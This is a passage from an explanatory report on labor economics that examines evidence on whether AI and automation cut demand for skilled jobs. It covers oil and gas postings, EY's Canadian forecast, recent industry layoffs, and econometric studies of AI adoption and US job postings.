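| Manual | Stamina, strength, body coordination | Down the most |
| Perception | Night vision, locating sounds | Down |
| Management | Administrative work, recording information, planning | Down |
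| Supervision | Coordinating others, building teams | Down |
| Cognitive | Listening, inductive reasoning | Down |
| Analytics and mathematics | Number skills, data analysis | Almost none |
| Equipment | Maintenance, repair, troubleshooting | Up |
| Quality control | Inspection, programming, troubleshooting | Up |
| Problem solving | Critical thinking, inductive reasoning | Up |

The suggestion that skilled jobs are at risk comes mainly from the declines in management and supervision, which surprised the researchers. But the "management" factor consists largely of administrative activities, documenting and processing information, and has little to do with managing people. This is the clerical work that Autor and colleagues in 2003 already expected computers to take over. Engineering managers are not at risk because they spend less time on paperwork, and the Gulf rankings place their occupation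 first.

Supervision is closer to what most people mean by management, so its decline is more interesting. The researchers attribute it to email and online meetings, which let people work together without going through a supervisor. They also give the example of a passenger who orders an Uber and no longer needs a dispatcher. Neither example is evidence about oil companies, where supervision might also have declined because firms removed layers of management to save money.

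The same skill can also appear under several factor labels. Inductive reasoning belongs to both the cognitive factor, which fell, and the problem-solving factor, which rose. "Interacting with computers" belongs to the management, quality control and analytics factors, which moved in three different directions. Reasoning and computer skills can therefore appear to have become more or less important, depending on the factor chosen.

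### Where the change over time comes from

The researchers pooled postings from a single period, so they have no earlier set to compare with. The difference between 2008 and 2015 comes entirely from the two editions of O*NET. The postings only determine how much each occupation counts in the average.

Suppose the industry has two occupations. O*NET's rating for supervision falls by 0.4 in the first and rises by 0.1 in the second, and the postings give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The average change is then

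0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.25

The result is −0.25 whether employers advertised 3,000 jobs in the first year and 500 in the last or the reverse, as long as the overall mix is the same. It therefore doesn't distinguish a boom in hiring from a collapse.

Changing the weights can reverse the result. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the same two ratings give +0.05. When Alibasic and colleagues kept the same O*NET ratings but took their weights from the university syllabuses instead of the postings, analytics went from falling slightly to rising, while equipment and quality control went from rising to falling.

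The weights from the postings made much less difference. The main chart of the 2008–2015 changes uses O*NET alone, without weights. Adding weights from the postings to the five factors from factor analysis altered the sizes of the changes but left their directions broadly the same, so O*NET alone was enough to show which skills were rising and falling.

The ratings are also not specific to the industry or the region. The study applies O*NET's entry for mechanical engineers, which covers those who design cars and air conditioners in Ohio, to those who maintain pumps in Kuwait. O*NET also updates only part of its database at a time, so a rating in the 2015 edition may predate 2015. The results are better read as a rough account of how US work changed over seven years, weighted toward occupations whose descriptions resemble oil and gas advertisements.

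### The fall in oil prices

Even a real decline in oil and gas postings would not have proved that automation was the cause, because the price of oil fell steeply from 2014. In autumn 2015, a few months into the study's period, Chevron and ConocoPhillips each announced plans to cut about 10% of their staff (Fortune, 2015). Both were preparing for a long period of low prices.

Low prices do not affect all oil jobs equally. A company that stops looking for new oil needs fewer geologists and drilling crews, but it still has to keep its existing wells running. Its remaining job advertisements would then lean towards maintenance and inspection, as they might if the company were shifting to automated equipment.

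Oil prices also affect automation. When oil is cheap, companies have more reason to look for machines that save labour, but less money to spend on them. Adjusting for the oil price therefore wouldn't fully separate the effects of prices and automation. An event study of occupations within the industry could separate them better, but geologists would still be hard to account for, because their work is exposed to automation and also depends heavily on exploration budgets.

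### A forecast for Canada

The consultancy EY wrote *Preparing for the future now* (2020) with PetroLMI, a Canadian body that studies the oil and gas labour market. The report forecasts that by 2040 automation and AI could cut staff in Canada's upstream industry, which finds and extracts oil and gas, by up to 30% and replace half of job competencies, the skills that jobs require. Technical competencies are twice as likely to be automated as leadership ones, according to EY's press release, *Automation could gradually replace 50% of job competencies by 2040* (2020).

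The forecast uses scores rather than job postings. EY and PetroLMI listed 124 jobs and 65 competencies, and scored each competency from 0% to 100% on seven criteria. Economic benefit counts for a quarter of the total, and the other six criteria, which include predictability, technical feasibility and whether people would accept the change, count for an eighth each. A competency that scores 80% for economic benefit and 60% on everything else would get 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60, or 65%.

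These scores are judgements, and some assume part of what they are meant to show. Leadership competencies average 30% and technical ones 60%, and EY explains the low leadership figure partly by saying that people are unlikely to accept machines as leaders. That seems reasonable, but it is an opinion about the next twenty years. EY also sells advice on automation, and in the foreword its partner tells oil executives that the firm can help them with it. PetroLMI checked the findings, which gives them some support from outside the consultancy.

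On supervision, and also on equipment, the forecast points the other way from the O*NET results:

| Skill | Importance, 2008 to 2015 (Alibasic and colleagues) | Automation potential by 2040 (EY) |
|---|---|---|
| Building a team | Down, as part of supervision | 28% |
| Coordinating | Down, as part of supervision | 50% |
| Clerical work | Down, as part of management | 70% |
| Equipment maintenance | Up | 65% |
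| Quality control analysis | Up | 63% |
| Complex problem solving | Up | 23% |

The two columns agree on clerical work and on the difficulty machines will have with complex problems. They differ on supervising people and looking after equipment, so someone using them to choose a career in 2020 would have reached opposite conclusions about those tasks. They could both be right, because one describes the past and the other the future. More machines may have meant more maintenance work up to 2015, and later machines may do the maintenance.

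EY's job numbers are harder to accept. Its table of job families totals 84,778 jobs in 2019 and 38,670 in 2040, a fall of 54%, not 30%. Equipment operators lose 65% of their jobs, drilling workers 63%, geology staff 49%, and the family that includes engineers 46%. Because of inconsistent data, the table leaves out five groups of roles, including construction managers, drilling and well servicing, and shippers and receivers.

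The larger figure seems to come from treating automated competencies as lost jobs. For instance, EY gives jobs in land leasing an automation potential of 32% and then cuts their number by 32%. This ignores the possibility that workers will spend the saved time on other tasks or that demand will grow. Averaging EY's category scores over all 65 competencies gives about 45%, so "half of competencies" is closer to "the average competency is about half automatable" than to "machines will fully take over half of them".

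The forecast supports a mild version of the conclusion that Alibasic and colleagues reached about skilled and routine work. In the forecast, manual jobs lose the most, but every skilled group also loses some. It is the considered opinion of people who know the industry, and it deserves about as much weight as any other twenty-year forecast.

### The reasons companies gave for cuts in 2025 and 2026

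EY expected most of the reductions to come from attrition rather than mass layoffs. The industry has since had several rounds of mass layoffs, though the companies have mostly given reasons other than automation.

Chevron said in February 2025 that it would lay off 15% to 20% of its staff by the end of 2026. Reuters (2025) reported that it wanted to cut costs, simplify the business and complete its purchase of the oil producer Hess. Chevron expected to save up to $3 billion from a list of measures that began with "leveraging technology" and also included selling assets. ConocoPhillips announced job cuts of 20% to 25% after it bought Marathon Oil, and was still cutting jobs in Canada in October 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *ConocoPhillips Plans Job Cuts in Canada* (2026). Bloomberg's *Exxon to Cut 2,000 Workers as Oil Sector Job Losses Mount* (2025) reported that Exxon cut about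 2,000 jobs by merging small offices into regional hubs. A September 2025 article by TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, attributed the year's cuts across the industry to weaker crude prices and mergers.

BP's cuts are the most informative about skill. In July 2026, the company planned to remove about 700 of 8,500 "non-frontline" roles in what had been its production and operations business, according to The Straits Times' *BP to cut 700 jobs globally* (2026). BP expected no material change for operators, technicians and maintenance workers, whose jobs EY ranks among the most threatened by automation. The newer exposure scores, which put office work near the top and manual work near the bottom, would fit BP's choice better. However, BP said it aimed to simplify the company and raise profits, and non-frontline roles include both clerical and professional jobs.

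Companies have reasons to word their explanations carefully, so those explanations are weak evidence in either direction. "Simplification" may include both work that software now does and work that has moved abroad. GEO ExPro's *The mood music of the E&P geoscience job market* reports that a geoscientist at Imperial Oil, the Canadian company that Exxon controls, said the company was moving its whole geoscience division to India. If so, postings for geologists in Calgary would fall, and a researcher with only Canadian data might mistakenly attribute the drop to AI.

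### Prices rose in 2026, but employment did not

The oil price has since risen sharply. US crude averaged $59 a barrel when the Dallas Fed surveyed oil and gas executives in Texas and neighbouring areas in December 2025. By March 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, it was close to $100, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Dallas Fed survey* (2026). In the second quarter, the survey's index of business activity reached 46.1, its highest since 2022 (Dallas Fed, 2026). The index is the percentage of firms reporting an increase minus the percentage reporting a decrease.

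The oil price alone does not seem to drive employment, since jobs did not follow it. Texas lost more than 3,000 jobs in oil and gas exploration and production in 2026, an industry economist said in KTRH's *Texas Oil and Gas Exploration Jobs Are Seeing a Decline* (2026). Employment in US energy services was almost flat in October, at 627,538, according to MarineLink's *October Report Shows Stability in Energy Services Jobs Despite Global Uncertainty* (2026).

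One explanation is that companies didn't expect the high price to last. Seven in ten executives in the March survey thought it would end the year below $80, and few firms were rushing to change their production plans. Mergers were still removing duplicate jobs. The industry also needs fewer people for each barrel than it used to. Texas had over 300,000 exploration and production jobs in September 2014 and now has fewer than 200,000, according to KTRH, yet the state's output reached record levels in 2025. Axios' *Chevron to cut workforce by up to 20%* (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that Exxon cut its workforce by 17% between 2019 and early 2025 while its production boomed.

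This rise in output per worker is the best evidence in the industry that technology and reorganisation have reduced the need for labour. But much of the rise came before generative AI, and it doesn't show whether the lost jobs were skilled.

Counts of job postings don't help much with that either. TIPRO's oil and gas figures for Texas in November 2025 include 577 postings in crude oil extraction and 1,569 at filling stations with convenience stores, so a shop that hires more cashiers raises the industry's count. The counts also don't always track employment. World Oil's *Texas upstream employment declines, hiring demand remains strong, TIPRO says* (2026) reports that Texas lost 900 exploration and production jobs between January and February 2026, while TIPRO cited 8,554 postings as evidence that demand for workers was resilient. A month later, postings had risen by 7% and employment by 1,800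 jobs (TIPRO, 2026).

### Petroleum engineers and geologists

Figures for individual skilled occupations are more useful, although most are projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Petroleum Engineers* reports US employment of 18,500 in 2025 and projects 2% growth by 2035, compared with 8% for engineers as a whole. *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026) gives the bureau's estimate for 2024 as 19,600. A drop of 1,100 in an occupation this small could be partly due to sampling, so one year's change is weak evidence.

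The bureau also expects about 1,000 openings for petroleum engineers each year, or 10,000 over the decade, but only 400 additional jobs. Nearly all of the openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation.

Geologists have a somewhat worse job outlook in oil than elsewhere. The American Geosciences Institute's *U.S. Geoscience Employment Projections*, which uses the bureau's data and a broad definition of geoscience, projects that geoscience jobs in oil and gas extraction will fall from 10,490 in 2025 to 10,082 in 2035, or about 4%, while those in all industries grow by 5.3%. If AI were expected to do geologists' work in general, other industries should show a similar decline. The difference suggests that the projected fall has more to do with oil than with geology, though geoscience jobs differ between industries.

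GEO ExPro's article is the most direct account of why oil companies are hiring so few geologists. Its author, a geologist by background, bases it on conversations, so it is informed opinion and not a survey. He gives six reasons:

- Production has become more of an engineering business. In the shallow heavy-oil fields of Canada, companies drill one horizontal well after another and need little geological advice.
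- Western companies are moving geoscience jobs to cheaper countries.
- Chinese companies are winning more of the work and bring their own staff.
- Companies are acquiring exploration areas without committing to drill many wells there.
- AI can map faults in seismic data in about a tenth of the time a person takes, and lets one geologist monitor several wells at once.
- Work on storing carbon dioxide underground, which had kept many geologists employed, is losing momentum.

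Mapping faults is skilled work, and a tenfold saving is far above the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues required for a task to count as exposed. So at least one high-skilled occupation in the industry is losing some of its core work to machines. But AI is only one of the six reasons, and the article doesn't show how many jobs each accounts for. The other five would have reduced postings for geologists even without AI.

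Some employers are using AI to help engineers do more. Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and the oilfield services company SLB are introducing it across 120 drilling rigs to help engineers monitor and manage drilling, according to The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026). Adnoc wants to raise production to five million barrels a day by 2027. That would mean more drilling to supervise, so Adnoc could still need as many engineers even if AI reduces the work per rig.

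Demand for some newer skills was also growing before generative AI. *Analyzing the Roles and Competence Demand for Digitalization* (Georgiou, Mittas and colleagues, 2021) used 1,999 openings from three oil and gas job boards to map the digital roles that the industry wanted to fill. It attributed the industry's slow adoption of digital technology partly to a shortage of people with the right skills. Automation had by then created skilled vacancies that companies could not easily fill.

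Executives expected little change in employment in the short run. In the Dallas Fed's December 2025 survey, 57% thought their firm would employ the same number of people a year later, 23% expected fewer and 20% more. The Dallas Fed did not ask how much of the expected change was due to AI. It did ask exploration and production firms whether AI would lower the oil price they need to break even on a new well over the next five years. Of the small firms, 70% expected no reduction, while three-quarters of the large ones expected some. Only eight large firms answered, but such firms produce more than 80% of US oil and gas. If they adopt AI sooner, researchers could compare their job postings with those of firms that have not adopted it.

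## Do employers that adopt AI advertise fewer jobs?

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't is a more direct test than comparing occupations, because exposure scores measure only what AI could do. The two main US studies have different results. Between 2010 and 2018, workplaces whose jobs suited AI cut their advertising for non-AI jobs relative to other workplaces. Since 2023, firms and industries that use more AI have not advertised fewer jobs in total. The studies cover different periods and kinds of AI. They also measure adoption differently, which matters a lot because firms that adopt AI tend to be growing already.

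### Finding AI in postings from before ChatGPT

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) used US job postings from 2010 to 2018, well before generative AI reached most employers. AI at the time recognised images and speech, translated text and made predictions from data.

No survey recorded which workplaces used AI, so the economists relied on job postings. They reasoned that a workplace that adopts AI often hires someone to run it, and that the advertisement will name the techniques. They counted a posting as an AI posting if it asked for any of 33 skills, such as machine learning, neural networks or speech recognition. This approach misses employers that buy a finished AI product and need no specialist. It would also pick up companies that sell AI, so the economists left out the information industry and professional and business services.

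The study grouped postings by "establishment", meaning all of a firm's postings in one local labour market. A bank's Houston branches count as one establishment and its Dallas branches as another.

### Three scores for each establishment

The economists did not simply compare establishments that posted AI jobs with those that didn't, because a thriving establishment may hire AI specialists and everyone else at the same time. They looked instead at how well each establishment's work suited AI in 2010–12, before adoption took off:

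exposure = Σ (share of 2010–12 postings in an occupation × that occupation's AI score)

Suppose accountants have an exposure score of 0.8 and cleaners 0.1. An establishment with 70% of its postings for accountants and 30% for cleaners has an exposure of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. If the shares were reversed, its exposure would be 0.31.

Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis with three sets of occupation scores, because nobody knew which best described what AI could do. The first, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, was based on abilities, and the second, by Webb, was based on patents. For the third, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had online workers rate tasks on 23 questions about their suitability for machine learning. Some of these were tasks that no system could yet do.

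The scores differ for skilled work. Felten's score is high for managers, professionals and office staff. Webb's rises with pay but is low for office and sales jobs. The machine-learning score is high for office and sales jobs and low for professionals.

### The regression

For each establishment, the economists estimated

Δy = β × exposure + γ × controls + error

Here Δy is the change in postings between 2010–12 and 2016–18, and β is the extra change associated with one standard deviation more exposure. One standard deviation is a large difference in exposure, roughly the gap between finance and the mining and oil extraction sector. The controls include the establishment's industry, local labour market and firm size. Some versions compare only establishments of the same firm, such as a bank's Houston and Dallas branches.

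Many establishments posted no AI jobs, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. The economists therefore measured postings as ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which is defined at zero and behaves like a logarithm for larger numbers. A rise from 10 postings to 20 gives 0.69, as a logarithm would, but a rise from none to one gives 0.88, so the percentages for AI postings are only approximate.

### More AI jobs and fewer others

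The table shows the percentage change in postings that goes with one standard deviation more exposure:

| Score | AI postings, no controls | AI postings, same firm | Other postings, no controls | Other postings, same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | +16.0 | +16.5 | −13.8 | −4.8 |
| Webb | +6.6 | +5.9 | −17.2 | −2.2 |
| Machine-learning suitability | +3.8 | −3.0 | +7.0 | +1.0 |

Establishments more exposed to AI by Felten's score posted more AI jobs and fewer non-AI jobs overall. The fall in non-AI postings is much smaller within firms, which suggests that much of it reflects differences between firms. The results with Webb's score are similar but less stable, and the result for non-AI postings changes sign in one version. There is no consistent fall with the machine-learning score. Acemoglu and colleagues give that score less weight because it also predicts AI hiring poorly, which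 is reasonable, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

The timing supports the idea that AI had an effect. AI postings took off around 2015. Exposure to AI, as measured by Felten's score, was associated with almost no change in non-AI postings from 2010 to 2014 (−1.9%, well within the margin of error), but with a 12% fall from 2014 to 2018. Adding a control for exposure to ordinary software hardly changed the overall estimate.

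The effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on advertisements. When postings were converted into employment, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 7.2% fewer non-AI jobs by 2018. The standard error was 4.7 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no loss.

A fall was not inevitable, because the savings from AI can bring in more business. In the economists' model,

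% change in non-AI jobs = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

Here exposure is the percentage of work that AI can take over, π is the cost saving on that work, ρ is the share of the saving that reaches customers, and ε is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the work at a 30% saving and the firm passes all of the saving on to customers. Jobs fall by 4% if a 1% price cut raises sales by 3%, but rise by 2% if it raises sales by 5%. The negative estimates suggest that the savings were modest or that customers did not respond much to them.

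### Which skilled jobs were affected

Postings fell at establishments with many jobs that score high on Felten's and Webb's exposure measures, both of which give high scores to well-paid professional work. Postings did not fall consistently at establishments that score high on the machine-learning measure, where high scores go mostly to clerical and sales work. Controlling for the share of sales and administrative postings also left the estimate based on Felten's score nearly unchanged, at −12.4%. So the decline of routine office work does not seem to explain the fall in postings.

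But these figures are for whole workplaces, so a bank with many analysts could have cut its advertisements for receptionists instead. The economists found that postings for the exposed occupations also fell, on all three scores, but chose not to report the estimates. An establishment that happened to advertise for many analysts in 2010–12 would probably advertise for fewer later even without AI, and the method could not separate this from a decline caused by AI.

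The skills listed in postings are more informative. For each skill, the economists measured the change in the share of an establishment's non-AI postings that listed it. They then added up the decreases and the increases separately. If the share listing bookkeeping drops from 60% to 20% and the share listing data analysis rises from 10% to 40%, the establishment has a loss of 0.4 skills per posting and a gain of 0.3.

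The average establishment lost 4.7 skills per posting and gained 6.3. An establishment one standard deviation more exposed to AI by Felten's score lost another 0.83 and gained another 0.95, so its turnover in skills was about a sixth higher. Both changes were concentrated in engineering, analysis, marketing, finance and information technology. These are mostly skilled fields, so employers were changing what they wanted from professionals as well as replacing routine tasks. The extra losses also appear when comparing establishments of the same firm, but the extra gains do not, perhaps because firms added the new skills at every establishment or at headquarters.

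### Why the wider labour market showed no effect

The same study found no clear effect of exposure on employment by industry or occupation. Industries with one standard deviation more exposure had employment growth that was lower by 0.05 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.08.

The establishment estimates are relative, so work may have moved from more exposed establishments to less exposed ones in the same industry. The industry figures also stop in 2016, just after AI hiring took off.

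The effect on other job postings was probably too small to see. Within firms, a 10% increase in AI postings was associated with about 2.9% fewer non-AI postings. AI postings in finance rose nearly ninefold, or 218 log points, but the economists assumed that only 1.6% of that rise came from the exposure of existing tasks. This implies a fall in non-AI postings of 218 × 0.016 × 0.29, or about 1%, over the whole period. The calculation is rough, but a change of that size would be indistinguishable from the effects of everything else that happened to finance after 2010.

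One exception is that pay in occupations more exposed to AI by Felten's score grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2018, with a standard error of 0.06. The other two scores show no similar difference, and we would expect one or two of the 27 estimates in the same table to be statistically significant by chance.

### Total postings since 2023

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board note, looked for a decline in the years after ChatGPT. They combined Lightcast postings from September 2023 to November 2025 with a Census Bureau survey that asks about 1.2 million businesses, each every 12 weeks, whether they use AI or expect to within six months. They estimated

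log(new postings) = α + β × AI adoption k months earlier + controls + month effect + error

with k set to 1, 3, 6 and 12, since nobody knows how quickly hiring responds. The month effect removes anything that hit all employers at once, such as a rise in interest rates.

Liu and Webber measured adoption in two ways. One was the survey's figure for each of 72 industries. The other was the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills, for about a million firms. The estimates of β were:

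| Measure of adoption | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: businesses that use AI | 0.341 | 0.286 | −0.032 | 0.494 |
| Industry: businesses that plan to | 0.551 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Firm: share of postings for AI skills | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.028 | −0.0002 |
| The same, large firms only | 0.210 | 0.157 | 0.072 | 0.015 |

These numbers look large because they describe a move from no AI use to complete use. AI-related postings made up only 1.6% of the total at the average firm, so the first firm-level estimate amounts to 0.13% more postings (0.082 × 0.016). Liu and Webber treat this increase as zero and don't claim that AI caused it.

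The industry estimates are much less precise. About 10% of businesses used AI, so the six-month figure implies 0.3% fewer postings, with a plausible range from a 4% fall to a 3% rise. The estimates rule out a collapse in hiring but not a modest decline.

The firm-level estimates are precise, but they measure an unusual kind of adoption, in which a firm advertises for machine-learning skills. A company whose clerks all use a chatbot can therefore count as a non-adopter. In 2025, 5.5% of firms had an AI-related posting, about half the share that reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The reported rate jumped when the bureau widened the question to any business function.

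### How a steady total can hide a change

Suppose an insurer advertises 100 jobs a year, 40 of them for claims clerks and underwriters. It adopts AI, cuts those 40 to 25, and advertises 15 more jobs in sales and nursing. Total postings are unchanged, but claims clerks and underwriters have 15 fewer openings to apply for.

Liu and Webber say their results don't rule out that AI has sharply reduced demand for some occupations. If it has, they write, firms have made up for it by advertising other jobs. Their note is therefore good evidence against AI having caused the general slump in US postings, but it provides almost no evidence about whether demand was falling for skilled or routine jobs.

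### Adopters differ before they adopt

Large employers are much more likely to use AI. The Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of firms with any posting that mentions AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025, and that half of the top 1% of job advertisers had such a posting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census survey, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found higher use at younger and more productive firms.

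Employers that adopt AI would have hired differently from other employers even without it. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used, establishments that adopted AI increased their non-AI hiring, although those whose work suited AI cut it. The economists suspect that growing establishments are more likely to adopt AI, so they relied on exposure, or how well an establishment's work suits AI. But exposure is not random either, since an establishment full of managers and analysts may face other pressures, such as outsourcing, that one full of cleaners does not.

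*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses unusually direct data: the AI bills that 21,559 US firms paid through Ramp, a payments company. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so the paper compares them with firms that adopted later and spent at a similar rate. Firms that spent the most per employee had about 10% more staff over the next two years than this comparison would predict, while light spenders showed no clear change. The comparison helps, but a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire staff in the same month, and the hiring would still look like an effect of AI.

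The answer can even reverse depending on whether a study measures hiring or staff numbers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms, some of which bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code. A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release shows a 10.1% fall in technical hiring at adopters, but a 6.7% rise in the number of technical staff. Both changes result from a hiring boom in 2021, which was stronger at the firms that later adopted Copilot. Their hiring then had further to fall, but they kept the people they had hired.

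### Using contract dates

To get round this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and each had scheduled a review before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Buying new software is easier at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. Firms with early reviews were somewhat larger than those with late ones but otherwise similar, and allowing for size made little difference.

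A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If the whole difference in hiring came from the extra firms that bought Copilot, their hiring fell by 0.079 / 0.193 = 0.41 log points, or about 34%. A quarterly version of the estimate gives a 29% fall, with a range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so a fall is better supported than its exact size.

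Postings for technical jobs fell by 14%. The remaining ones stayed open about as long as before, so firms seem to have wanted fewer people, not just to have had trouble finding them. Hiring fell mainly in junior coding jobs. Hiring of accountants did not change, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

This is the strongest evidence so far that adopting AI can reduce an employer's demand for a skilled occupation. It is also compatible with the flat totals in the Federal Reserve note. Technical staff were about an eighth of the workforce at these firms. If their share of postings was similar, a 14% fall in technical postings would lower total postings by less than 2%, a change that could easily go undetected in the industry estimates.

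### Comparing firms with their own past

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study for Denmark's central bank, estimates each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measures how far employment later departed from it. Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to firms that reported no AI use. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment fell about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% in others.

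The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Large adopters stayed on trend overall but moved employment from exposed occupations to others, as in the insurer example. Small adopters employ too few people for their losses to show up in national figures. The economists don't claim that AI caused the difference, because a firm may adopt AI as part of a plan to stay small.

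Other European studies found no loss of work. Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports no effect on earnings or hours at Danish firms that adopted chatbots, but its data end in December 2024 and would cover only the beginning of the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, predicted AI adoption at EU firms from the rates at similar US firms. They found that adoption raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment.

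Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't is getting harder. The share of surveyed Danish firms that use AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues argue that the firms still without it are no longer a credible comparison group.

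## US job postings after ChatGPT

Researchers could still compare occupations even if every firm used AI, because most firms employ some people whose work AI can do and others whose work it can't. Economists at the World Bank and the Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas and New York have each made this comparison using US job postings from Lightcast. Those at the World Bank and the Dallas Fed conclude that generative AI has reduced demand for some kinds of work, while those at the New York Fed find little sign of this.

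The three studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In all three, postings for the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to postings for other occupations. The economists disagree about when the fall began and whether it is still growing.

### The event-study equation

A basic event study of occupations estimates

ln(postings) = αₒ + δₜ + Σ (βₖ × Eₒ × Qₖ) + error

with one observation for each occupation o in each quarter t. The terms are:

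- αₒ is the occupation's usual level of postings. Employers always advertise for more nurses than reservoir engineers, and this term removes the difference.
- δₜ is the change common to all occupations in a quarter, such as a general slump in hiring.
- Eₒ is the occupation's exposure to AI. It can be the score itself, or 1 for occupations above a cutoff and 0 for the rest.
- Qₖ is 1 in quarter k and 0 in all other quarters. The sum covers every quarter except the baseline, which is usually the last full quarter before ChatGPT.
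- βₖ is the result. It measures how far the gap between more and less exposed occupations in quarter k differs from the gap in the baseline quarter.
- The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If exposed postings go from 1,000 to 900 after the baseline quarter while other postings go from 2,000 to 2,200, β is ln(0.9) − ln(1.1), or −0.20. This difference in logs equals an 18% fall in exposed postings relative to other postings.

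Many studies also report one number for the whole period after the launch. They replace the quarterly terms with a single term that switches on when ChatGPT appears:

ln(postings) = αₒ + δₜ + β × Eₒ × After + error

Here β compares the average gap after the launch with the average gap before it, so it can't show when the gap opened. Suppose exposed postings, relative to others, stood at 100 from 2018 to 2021, dropped to 90 at the start of 2022 and stayed there. β would show a fall of about 8% after ChatGPT, although nothing changed after the launch. The quarterly version would show that the whole fall came earlier.

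Both versions assume that, without AI, the two groups would have followed parallel trends after the launch, so a difference in their trends before the launch casts doubt on both.

### The World Bank study

Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, used 285 million job postings from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each occupation on its exposure to AI and its vulnerability to substitution, meaning how likely employers were to use AI in place of the worker.

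Among occupations with similar exposure, postings for those in the more vulnerable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The gap was 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18% in the third, though the data cover only part of the third year.

Comparing jobs with similar exposure cancels out much of the boom and slump in hiring since the pandemic for jobs that people can do from home, if both halves of the comparison contain such jobs. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in posting trends between the two halves before ChatGPT's launch.

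The code and most of the supporting files are public in Liu, Yu and Wang (2025), *Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*. World Bank staff who had not written the paper reran the code and reproduced its results. The package includes event studies with other exposure scores and without control variables, as well as a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. These checks guard against coding errors and results that depend on the choice of exposure score, but they can't show whether something other than AI hurt the more vulnerable occupations after 2022.

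### What the World Bank figures say about skilled work

The 12% figure probably reflects routine office work more than skilled work, because of how the study measures vulnerability. Liu and colleagues list among their data Pizzinelli and colleagues' "AI complementarity" score, which rates how much a job's conditions favour keeping a person in charge. This score is higher for jobs with heavy responsibility, serious consequences for mistakes, face-to-face contact and long training, and lower for routine jobs. The substitution score seems to be roughly the reverse of this one.

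AI could help both payroll clerks and judges a great deal, because both work mainly with documents and rules. The clerk would have a high substitution score, but the judge would have a low one because people want a human to be accountable for the verdict. A fall in postings for clerks relative to those for judges would still be largely consistent with the old view that machines replace routine work and help skilled workers.

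Liu and colleagues also report larger falls for some groups:

| Group of postings | Relative fall in more vulnerable occupations |
|---|---|
| Administrative support | 40% |
| Professional services | 30% |
| No extensive experience required | 20% |
| No advanced degree required | 18% |

The replication files label the results in the first two rows as estimates by industry, so they don't show that clerks lost 40% of their openings and professionals 30%. In US statistics, the administrative and support industry includes temporary-employment agencies, call centres, cleaning companies and security firms. Professional services includes law, accounting, engineering and consulting firms, all of which employ receptionists and bookkeepers as well as professionals. The 30% means that, within professional services, postings for the more vulnerable occupations fell relative to postings for the less vulnerable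 ones. A law firm that stopped advertising for document clerks and kept hiring lawyers would contribute to this relative fall.

The education result also mixes skilled and unskilled jobs. An advanced degree in the United States normally means a master's or higher, so the jobs that require no advanced degree would include many that are high-skilled by the usual definition, such as a petroleum engineering job that requires only a bachelor's. Still, the result suggests that the most educated workers were better protected than the rest.

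### The Dallas Fed study

Dodini and Smith measured exposure with Anthropic's score and compared occupations within the same industry. They found that postings for more exposed occupations had fallen 5% relative to those for less exposed ones by the end of 2023, and about 8% by early 2025.

Those figures are for a ten-point difference in exposure, which is large on this scale. Average exposure in the data appears to be about 4%, so a job ten points above average would be more than three times as exposed as the average job.

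The economists also followed Texas firms that posted jobs throughout the period, and found that new firms needing fewer people did not explain the result. Existing firms whose earlier postings were more exposed cut their job advertising by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. The jobs they still advertised also involved fewer automatable tasks. If a firm had been ten points more exposed before ChatGPT, the share of these tasks in its later postings was two percentage points lower, which is nearly half of the average.

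Part of that last change may be a statistical accident, as with the workplace estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues. Firms that happened to advertise for many programmers before 2022 would probably have advertised for fewer later anyway.

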